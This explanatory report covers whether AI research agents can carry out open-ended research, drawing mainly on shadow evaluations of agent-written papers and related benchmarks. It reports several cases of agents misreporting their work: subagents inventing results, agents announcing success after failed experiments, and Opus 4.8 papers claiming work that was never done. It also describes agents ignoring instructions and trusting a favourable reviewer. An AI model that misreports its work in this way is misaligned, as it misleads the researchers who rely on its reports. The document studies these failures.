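# Autonomy and creativity as limits of AI research agents

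## What research agents do, and what autonomy and creativity mean

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor and rented computers, to carry out a research task in many steps. Given a question, it can search the literature, write and debug programs, run experiments, analyse the results and draft a paper. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as the latest stage of a long effort to automate scholarship, which began with indexing and retrieval and went on to citation linking and summaries.

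Agents already do much of the technical work of AI research. The dispute is about their autonomy and creativity. Autonomy is how much of a project an agent carries out without a person setting its direction, correcting it or restarting it. Creativity is the production of ideas that are new and valuable. Both matter for forecasts of AI progress, because agents that could do AI research unaided would help build their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

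### From a question to a draft

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, documented one agent's project from start to finish. The project's question, which came from a paper that was not yet public, was whether a researcher can break down, measure and control a language model's personas as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. A persona here is a stable pattern of behaviour, and the weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The agent had to produce a method for shifting a chosen behaviour through the weights, evidence on whether such shifts are independent and can combine, and at least one test of how they affect a behaviour the agent had not trained for.

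The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs software around it, called a scaffold, to act on its output. The scaffold here was OpenClaw. A scaffold of this kind sends the model its instructions and the record of the work so far, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to open a web page or start a training job. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the agent reports that it has finished or a budget runs out. This agent had a Linux machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for graphics processors, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

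After a literature review, the agent set out to show that traits trained into a model's weights would carry over to behaviours outside the training. It found no such effect in an early test, so it dropped the claim and developed the negative result instead, replicating it on several sizes of the Qwen model and on Llama 3. An AI reviewer scored the first draft 3 out of 10 and rejected it, and the agent then ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had demanded. A later comparison with a rival method, using the same training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. On the last day the agent spent nine hours on a new method that failed, recorded the failure and finished the paper.

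An agent can hand parts of such work to helper agents, or subagents, which are other instances of a model that start with an empty record and a narrow task. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases across their runs in which a helper invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught all five.

Memory is a harder constraint. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a days-long project outgrows it. The scaffold then condenses the older part into a summary, and the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out unless it is also saved in a file. The persona agent could keep a running research log, which it needed because a fault in OpenClaw crashed its session five times. After each crash, it had to resume work from its project files and a short note about the error. It still missed some instructions,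 and the finished paper ran over the page limit. Beneventano and colleagues argue that long projects need what they call explicit project state, which means structured records of outlines, source choices, results and caveats that the agent can look up and revise. An agent that relies on repeated prompting instead tends to lose earlier constraints.

A subagent reviewed the paper, seeing only the finished PDF and a review form from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Such criticism can improve a text, but Beneventano and colleagues distinguish it from verification. A reviewer that reads only the paper can notice that a claim looks unsupported, but it can't establish that the experiment ran correctly without access to the code and data. The final judgement on the persona draft therefore went to the people who had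 written the unpublished paper and spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues call this design a shadow evaluation.

### Where people still act

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. A list like this is needed to say which parts of the work agents have taken over. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, which is itself too coarse for this purpose. Its entry for computer scientists, for example, begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". The table sets Epoch AI's six phases beside the persona project.

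| Phase | What it covers | Who acted in the persona project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The original authors wrote the question and helped to set the budgets; the agent chose its own path |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The agent |
| Build | Code and datasets | The agent |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | The agent, after people repaired the scaffold |
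| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The agent and its AI reviewers; the original authors judged the outcome |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The agent; people asked for a more readable rewrite |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI completes it with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI's staff assign the ratings themselves and describe them as quite subjective.

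In the persona project, people chose the question and judged the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, reports a similar division of work. People still set the research priorities and select the ideas and results that deserve more work. They also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by Epoch AI's phases and found that every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, because a decision takes far fewer words than a codebase and the figures reflect what researchers chose to delegate.

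Scientists outside the companies share the "decide" phase with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists who were exploring possible directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Those developing a specific research question typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Scientists followed up on about a third of requests to clarify, check or revise the output. The study only covers the use of an assistant, and scientists who hand over a whole project may divide the work differently.

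### Four meanings of autonomy

Claims that an agent worked "autonomously" can refer to four things: who set the goal, who noticed failure, how long the agent worked alone, and whether it learned from the work.

In the persona project, people set the goal. The original authors gave no hints about promising paths, so the agent had real choices about method. But it never had to judge whether the question deserved a week of work, which an agent that picks its own questions would have to do.

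Some failures are obvious, such as a program crashing, but an experiment too small to settle anything produces no error message, so someone has to notice the problem. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times during their runs, to repair the fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a rewrite because the prose was impenetrable. Such help is also common in ordinary use. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents completed successfully. Over six months, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of these tasks. A success rate alone can therefore make agents look more independent than they are.

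The length of an agent's unaided work can mean the elapsed time or the time a person would need for the same task. Researchers often report the second as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The two measures can differ greatly, since an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times within a few hours.

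Learning is the easiest of the four to overlook. A person who spends a month on a project usually gets better at that kind of work. An agent's model normally keeps the same weights throughout a run, so the agent has to write down its lessons and then use them. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by researchers at Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept notes on a complex board game but played no better after 30 trials. One board game is a narrow test, but it shows that giving an agent a place to write notes doesn't ensure that it will learn.

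Published scales of autonomy mostly track something simpler, the role that is left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels:

1. The user is an operator, who directs every action.
2. The user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent.
3. The user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent calls on only when it fails or reaches a risky step.
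5. The user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* puts The AI Scientist, an early system for writing whole papers, at level 5. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers differ mostly in what they mean by autonomy. Level 5 describes the controls that designers gave the user, and a system at that level can still do poor research. On one scale in the survey, "full autonomy" describes ability and applies only to a system that can perform all tasks without oversight. The user's role still matters for safety rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

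### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

How much autonomy an agent needs depends on the task. In a verifiable task, a program or a fixed metric can score the result. The standard example is lowering a training loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. In *autoresearch*, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an agent changes the training code of a small language model, runs it, checks the score and tries again. Because a person has set the goal and the metric shows each failure immediately, the agent can run many trials alone without having to decide what counts as progress.

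The persona question has no such number. To find out whether personas are controllable, a researcher has to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and what evidence would settle the question. The agent measured each trait partly by counting words from a list for that trait. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the original authors, objected that this measure might be circular, because training a model on cheerful text and then counting cheerful words could make the control look better than it was. A higher count would not have resolved his objection. Research is open-ended in this sense when the researcher has to choose the method, decide what counts as evidence and decide when to stop.

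Many tasks fall in between. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark of 15 open scientific problems, each a follow-up that a scientist proposed to their own earlier paper. The agent receives the paper with its code and data, and must return a new paper, new code and logs. Nobody knows the answer yet, but the scientist has already chosen the direction and set the conditions for success, and graders work from rubrics.

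A verifiable task can still be difficult and far from routine. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can confirm a proof that took great ingenuity to find. The checker removes doubt about whether the attempt succeeded. Beneventano and colleagues therefore treat the strength, cost and speed of the available checks as limits on autonomy.

### Creativity and open-endedness

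An idea is creative only if it is both new and valuable. That excludes a random string of letters, which is almost certainly new but has no value, and a correct result that everyone in the field already knows. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Research needs the second kind, but when a model has trained on a large share of published text, it can be hard to tell whether an idea is new or only unfamiliar to the reader.

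Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea. Combination means joining familiar ideas that had been separate. A small example is Africa's suggestion, in his review of the persona draft, to choose the traits from the five-factor model of personality psychology instead of using the ones the agent had apparently hand-picked. Exploration means searching a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed. Agents at the company Prime Intellect did this when they looked for settings that would train a small language model, NanoGPT, faster.

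Transformation changes the rules of the space, making possible ideas that made no sense before. The classic example is non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians reached by giving up one of Euclid's postulates. A more modest example is the prior-fitted network, the subject of the second paper that Kirgis and colleagues used. Predicting from a table of data usually meant training a model on that table, but a prior-fitted network takes the table as input and predicts in a single pass, with no further training. The boundaries are not sharp, and whether a step counts as exploration or transformation depends partly on how one describes the space.

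Boden's categories apply to single ideas. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, ask about a whole stream of them. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of an observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer has seen the output up to time $t$ and uses it to predict the item that will appear at a later time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction. The output is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

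$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. The output is learnable if, for any $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that a longer history always makes a given item easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other allows. A television showing random noise is learnable at first, but it stops being novel once the observer has worked out the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it stays novel, but the past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is novel and learnable also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs would be novel to a mouse but impossible for it to learn from, while a student of aerospace engineering could find the series both novel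 and learnable. The definition accounts for value through the choice of error measure, which determines what the observer considers worth predicting.

By this definition, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies during training that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. It did so within the fixed rules of one game. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems whose novelty runs out, such as AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world and whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They argued in 2024 that general-purpose models were not yet open-ended. An agent could answer one open-ended research question well and still fall short of this standard, which requires it to keep producing new and intelligible results.

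### Three views

Sceptics such as Kirgis and colleagues think agents can do the engineering of research but not the research itself, because they fail at the judgement and creative problem-solving that open-ended questions demand. Others expect this gap to close quickly, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI research could also speed up while the gap remains, if agents take over enough of the engineering and progress depends less on open-ended work than the sceptics suppose.

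## The view that agents can do the engineering of research but not the research

The persona project was half of an experiment that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University conceived with colleagues to test an assumption behind many forecasts of AI progress. Agents had begun to beat human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster, and the forecasters assumed that the rest of AI research would follow. Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the experiment, doubt this because the two kinds of work require different abilities. An agent can raise a score through repeated trial and error, known as hill climbing, without knowing which hypotheses are worth testing or when an approach has failed so badly that it should start over.

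On this view, agents in mid-2026 could do the engineering of AI research but couldn't yet do open-ended research at the level of a leading conference. The claim is about whole projects that an agent completes alone. Its proponents accept that agents help researchers a great deal, and they leave open how much AI progress depends on open-ended research.

### What the older tests leave out

In most earlier tests, a program scores the agent. In MLE-Bench, agents compete in 75 data-science contests from the website Kaggle. In PostTrainBench, they have a fixed time to train small language models to do better on question-answering tests. Anyone can repeat such a test cheaply and get an objective result. But the test's builder has already picked the problem, the measure of success and often the data, so an agent with poor judgement about what to study could still score very well.

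A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, which allows open-ended work. The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It starts from a topic, looks for open questions in existing work and pursues several lines of experiment at once. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, it then writes and runs its own code, drafts the manuscript and checks the figures with a model that can read images. In 2025 its developers submitted three papers by a second version, AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

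In the same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* presented such papers as a turning point that could either speed up discovery or overwhelm it with mediocre work.

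Kirgis and colleagues think that a paper's acceptance shows little about research ability, because conference reviewing is erratic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS asked two committees to review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Both figures can be true because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on half of those, they disagree on about 25. Many reviewers also lack expertise in the exact subject of the papers they review, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line.

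Selective reporting makes the problem worse. An agent can produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The number of submissions is public for AI Scientist-v2, and one of its three workshop submissions was accepted. That is a modest result, since workshops accept less finished work than the main conference does.

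### Two shadow evaluations

A shadow evaluation keeps the open question but replaces the anonymous reviewer with researchers who have answered it in an unpublished paper, so the agent can't look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues ran two of these tests, on papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The second agent had the same model, scaffold, model credit and six days as the persona agent, and each had to write a paper fit for a top conference.

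One paper was the persona study. The other concerned TabPFN, a prior-fitted network that makes predictions from tables of data. Such a model can lose accuracy when new data no longer resemble the examples it received, for instance when a hospital begins to treat a different group of patients. Nobody notices, because the correct answers often arrive late or never. The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when accuracy had fallen but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The detector also had to exploit something particular to prior-fitted networks, so that the same idea would work less well, or not at all, on an ordinary classifier.

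David Africa reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. Each gave NeurIPS review scores and rejected the paper.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
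| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Africa mainly objected that the personas paper served no clear purpose. The agent had compared changing a model's weights with steering its activations (the signals inside the model as it runs) as ways to control its behaviour. When both methods had the same capacity, changing the weights worked no better, so the paper gave no practical reason to prefer it. The choice of five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) also looked arbitrary to him, and the results didn't hold when the agent expanded the set to ten.

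The agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the network, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In place of the detector, the agent offered a test that used only the model's outputs, which Nguyen recognised as either an existing method or part of another. The test scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

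The highest mark either paper received was a 3 for originality, which doesn't fit the simple view that agents lack ideas. Africa thought the approach seemed new, though built mainly on earlier work. He criticized what the agent did with it.

### The Personas run by the clock

In pilot runs the agents had rushed into writing, so the team barred them from starting a paper before hour 48 unless a critic subagent judged that they had explored enough. Under this rule, the Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods.

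The agent tested the first method, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two. It ended exploration after five hours, and the critic approved its first request to stop. The rule had little effect because the only check on the agent stopping too early was another AI model.

Within the first ten hours the agent also gave up its most ambitious aim, the claim about behaviours outside the training, after one early test found no effect. A researcher might have asked whether the test was large enough to detect an effect, or whether the training texts were too narrow. The agent instead took the result as final and repeated the test to confirm it, using about seven hours of processor time for each repetition.

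The agent spent most of the remaining days reviewing and revising its paper. Over four drafts, its own reviewer's score rose only from 3 to 4 out of 10, while the list of weaknesses grew from 10 items to 20. At hour 120, the original deadline, the agent submitted a paper that its reviewer still rated a "weak reject", along with a list of what it would do with more time. The team gave it another day, which it spent mainly on the nine-hour experiment that failed.

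By then the agent had used about $1,130 of its $3,000 budget for model calls and $392 of its $500 budget for graphics processors, so it did run large experiments. But it had chosen the paper's direction in the first five of 144 hours and did not revisit that choice in its later work.

### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and identified five recurring failures. The first was poor judgement about the standard for publishable research. Both agents drew broad conclusions from small or artificial data. The Personas agent trained on short collections of text written by hand or generated with the model. The TabPFN agent used real tables but altered them artificially, and used naturally shifted data only in its final checks. The agents also trusted the most favourable reviewer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early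 drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports, although another reviewer had warned that "the results hinge on n=1 cells", meaning single observations.

The agents also failed at creative problem-solving, but only after their early ideas had failed. Both experts thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first attempts. When the evidence was weak, the agents needed to reframe the question, design a better experiment or find a stronger test of the same idea, but they usually just added qualifications and claimed less. Africa noted during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". In its last self-review, the agent even raised a version of his objection to counting words, asking how a fixed word list could tell a verbose text from one on a particular topic, but the finished paper still used word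 counts as its main measure.

The clearest case of poor backtracking comes from the TabPFN run. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it changed the goal and argued that the detector couldn't exist. It did backtrack on a small scale, rerunning experiments and adding checks when a reviewer asked for them. It could have started a subagent with no record of the failed attempts to take a fresh look at the problem. Both agents routinely used subagents, but rarely for this purpose.

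The agents also managed their resources badly. Both often checked how much money, processor time and time before the deadline they had left. Yet both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The team suspects that the models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly.

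The last failure was instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged rules at the start and later ignored them. The team had given each agent one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used its credit. Both papers exceeded the length limits for the abstract and the full paper, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Repeated condensing of the record probably caused the drift.

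These failures differ in how easily better software might fix them. A program can count pages, or restart an agent that stops with money left. It is much harder to write a rule for deciding when an agent's evidence is too thin or its idea is no longer worth pursuing. After the pilot runs, the team tried to do this by asking a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the logs and improve the scaffold. But Fable 5 made mistakes similar to those it was supposed to correct. It gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules around without addressing the underlying problems.

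### What the agents did well

The engineering went better than the team had expected. Before the runs, the team asked twelve collaborators whether an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Nine of the eleven who answered expected this to happen, but neither agent got stuck. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to outside reviewers by web and email, and assembled finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and repaired it. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was the bug in OpenClaw.

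Both agents also reported bad results openly. They started with claims that would have made more attractive papers, but dropped those claims when the evidence contradicted them. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented data, and both agents supplied code to reproduce their results. Nguyen, who gave the lower score, called the honesty of the paper he reviewed "commendable".

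The runs even produced a few findings that interested the experts. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Personas agent trained models only on the style of such answers and found that the bad behaviour didn't spread. Africa thought this result was significant because it was unexpected. The agent found it while testing whether traits carry over to untrained behaviours. It had planned to show a positive effect, and the result left the main question largely unanswered.

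### The same question with another model

One possible explanation for the failures was that OpenClaw had limited the model's performance. To test this, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI makes for its own models. They kept the budgets and nearly all of the instructions, but if the agent finished with time and money left, a second instance of the model now reviewed the paper and the agent had to continue.

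This prevented early stopping, but GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and began to scale up a promising solution only when little remained. That left a few hundred dollars for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution.

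The rerun was somewhat better. GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a dataset that had shifted in the real world, which the first agent had mostly neglected. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. The same weaknesses in experiment and contribution appeared again under different software, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. However, this was one run on one question, and its scaffold had received less work than the scaffold for the main runs.

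### How far the evidence reaches

Two questions are a small basis for a claim about AI research in general. The team chose both questions to represent empirical work at a top conference. Agents might do better on incremental questions that need less invention. In-depth grading takes an expert days, so this kind of test will stay small. Benchmarks with dozens of tasks can't replace it, because they leave out the choices the shadow evaluations were meant to examine.

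The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had a preferred answer to the question. Africa wrote in a side comment, which he said he wouldn't put in a review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That is the bias one would worry about. But his and Nguyen's formal complaints are about things an outsider can check: hand-picked traits, a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, and a method that already existed. A friendlier reviewer might have given a 3, but would probably not have recommended acceptance.

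A larger difficulty is that the instructions required the agents to submit something and gave them no option to report that six days hadn't been enough. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative paper. The experiment also lacked a human comparison. The original authors had months and far more processor time, and no one gave a capable researcher the same question for six days. Many capable researchers would probably have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the experts criticised the choice of experiments and data far more than their quantity, and that both agents left resources unused. This answers the objection that the budget was too small, but it doesn't establish how much better a person would have done.

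The team's coauthors don't agree on the diagnosis. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning or judgement, and others "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to an early idea and then interprets later evidence in light of it. These are hard to tell apart from the logs, because each would produce a narrow paper that never changes course. A scaffold that forces several fresh starts might help a lot if agents only get locked in, but agents that can't tell a strong result from a weak one would also choose badly among the fresh starts. Seven of the twelve collaborators had named creativity and judgement beforehand as the most likely cause of failure, so the official diagnosis is the one most of them expected. Some members of the core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement isn't imminent, and they list this among their possible biases.

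Critics still see the scaffold as part of the problem. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports the view that tighter constraints on the agent would partly solve it. Kapoor told *Nature* that he thought fully automating open-ended research was still far off, and his team said it was continuing to improve the scaffold.

Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, the strongest model available at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but don't appear to have published any of those results by early December 2026.

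### Independent tests

Other groups had reached similar conclusions with the models of 2025, although their agents failed at more basic things. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report by the research group Lossfunk, describes four attempts to take an idea from conception to publication. Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the four projects failed. In one of them, a planned method for searching through future actions was reduced to a standard learning algorithm when the training runs timed out. In another case, the system still tested its hypothesis although its baseline performed 95% below the established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

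Lossfunk's list of failures overlaps with the later one from Princeton. It includes lost context, poor scientific taste, and a habit of simplifying a plan when it gets difficult. It also includes two faults that the shadow evaluations didn't find in their main agents: insisting on outdated software from the training data, and announcing success when an experiment had plainly failed.

The fourth project ended in a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI as the main author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The agents had measured how much a model's answers varied to try to detect attempts to break its safeguards. This failed, and the system then investigated why. It found that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector treated low variation as normal. The TabPFN agent also turned a failed method into a negative paper, but its paper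 was received far worse. Lossfunk's paper identified a mechanism that explained the failure, while the TabPFN paper inferred a general impossibility from a few attempts. Lossfunk put its project at 95% autonomous, but people supplied much of the judgement by selecting the ideas, steering the agents with prompts and toning down exaggerated claims.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) designed *ResearchGym*, a test that requires new ideas but can still be scored. They took five well-regarded conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept its data, older methods and scoring program. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, with 12 hours and $10 of model credit per attempt.

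The agent beat the older methods in one of 15 runs. In that run, on explaining predictions from time series, it also outscored the published method on one of two measures (0.589 to 0.463) but fell short on the other (0.525 to 0.602). Extending the best run on each paper by 12 hours and $10 didn't help. The agent's ideas were also more alike than their names suggested. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones, every method combined a small set of added weights with a penalty for changing important weights.

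One part of the study counts against the view that agents fail mainly at ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave some runs a short description of the published paper's central idea, which should have helped a lot if choosing an idea were the main obstacle. On continual learning, the run with this hint reached 89% of the published score, about the same as the best run without it. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint and wrote a sound plan, but its program never generated the data the method needed, and it ended below 2% of the published score. The hint did seem to help on a materials-science text task, where the score rose from 49% to 83%. Overall, Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that execution held the agent back more than ideas did.

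A 2025 agent with $10 thus struggled with engineering that a 2026 agent with $3,000 could do. The difference in budget makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the models. Still, the comparison suggests that the boundary between engineering and research isn't a fixed limit on what agents can do, and that their poor judgement may have become noticeable only once they could run the experiments.

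Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to the natural sciences. They had specialised agent systems write full papers on questions from published studies, and experts in each field compared the results with the originals. The paper's title, *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, is also its conclusion. As Kirgis and colleagues note, the graders hadn't written the original studies, so they had less reason to favour a particular answer. But the answers were already public, so an agent might have seen them in its training data or on the web.

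All of these tests gave the agent a question or had people select one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that formulated its own and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. These ratings are weak evidence because no one calibrated them against human decisions, but they are consistent with the shadow evaluations.

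How bad the agents look depends partly on the standard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a discussion of large teams of agents, reports that the drafts its authors checked were "not obviously worse than an average paper in the same fields". Africa and Nguyen used a higher standard, a conference that rejects most submissions, so the two findings are compatible. An agent that writes average papers could already increase the number of papers while adding little to the work that advances a field.

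*Into the Unknown* is the closest test of newer models. Nine agents each attempted its 15 scientific problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds of prompting to continue. In about half of the problems, the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. The researchers read the logs of 64 runs and found insufficient backtracking in 34, meaning that the agent noticed it had missed a requirement, then documented the shortfall or carried on with a poor solution. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its target and did worse on all three materials in a transfer test, then wrote the paper anyway.

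The marking was strict, since a submission had to pass every item. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked required files or records, such as a plan time-stamped before the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions, including its own. With the pass mark lowered to 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of the 15 problems.

The benchmark results also cast some doubt on the claim that agents can do the engineering. Opus 4.8 had reported its work honestly in the shadow evaluations, but on this benchmark the judge found that nine of its 15 papers claimed work it never did, and that none of the 15 matched its code. An agent that can run every step of a project but misreports some of them still needs a person to check the engineering. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model from the same company, passed 90% of the items on integrity, against 65% for Opus 4.8, and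 80% of the items on the research itself, against 60%.

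## The view that the remaining gap is closing fast

The gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 suggest that judgement and creativity may be skills that models pick up later than coding. If so, the fact that a mid-2026 agent stops exploring after five hours is little evidence of how the models of 2028 will behave. People who hold this view mostly accept the sceptics' description of current agents, but they doubt it will stay true for long.

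In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a detailed case for this view in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They used the company's internal data as well as public benchmarks, so outsiders can't check much of their evidence.

### A skill that arrives late

Favaro and Clark compare Claude to an employee gaining experience. A new employee fixes a button reported as broken. Later, the employee receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. They say Claude can now find its own method once it has a goal, and that it matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. They concede that it is still far worse than people at choosing goals. People are also better at judging which results to trust and when an approach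 is a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues found the same weaknesses in their two agents.

The case therefore depends on how fast Claude is improving. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but the comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code.

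That test has a fixed score, but Anthropic also looked at its engineers' most open-ended requests, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these, as judged by another instance of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. The engineer didn't know the cause but could tell that a fix had worked if the jobs stopped crashing. The agent in the persona project had no such signal, so "open-ended" covers easier cases here than in the shadow evaluations.

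A third test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the record up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

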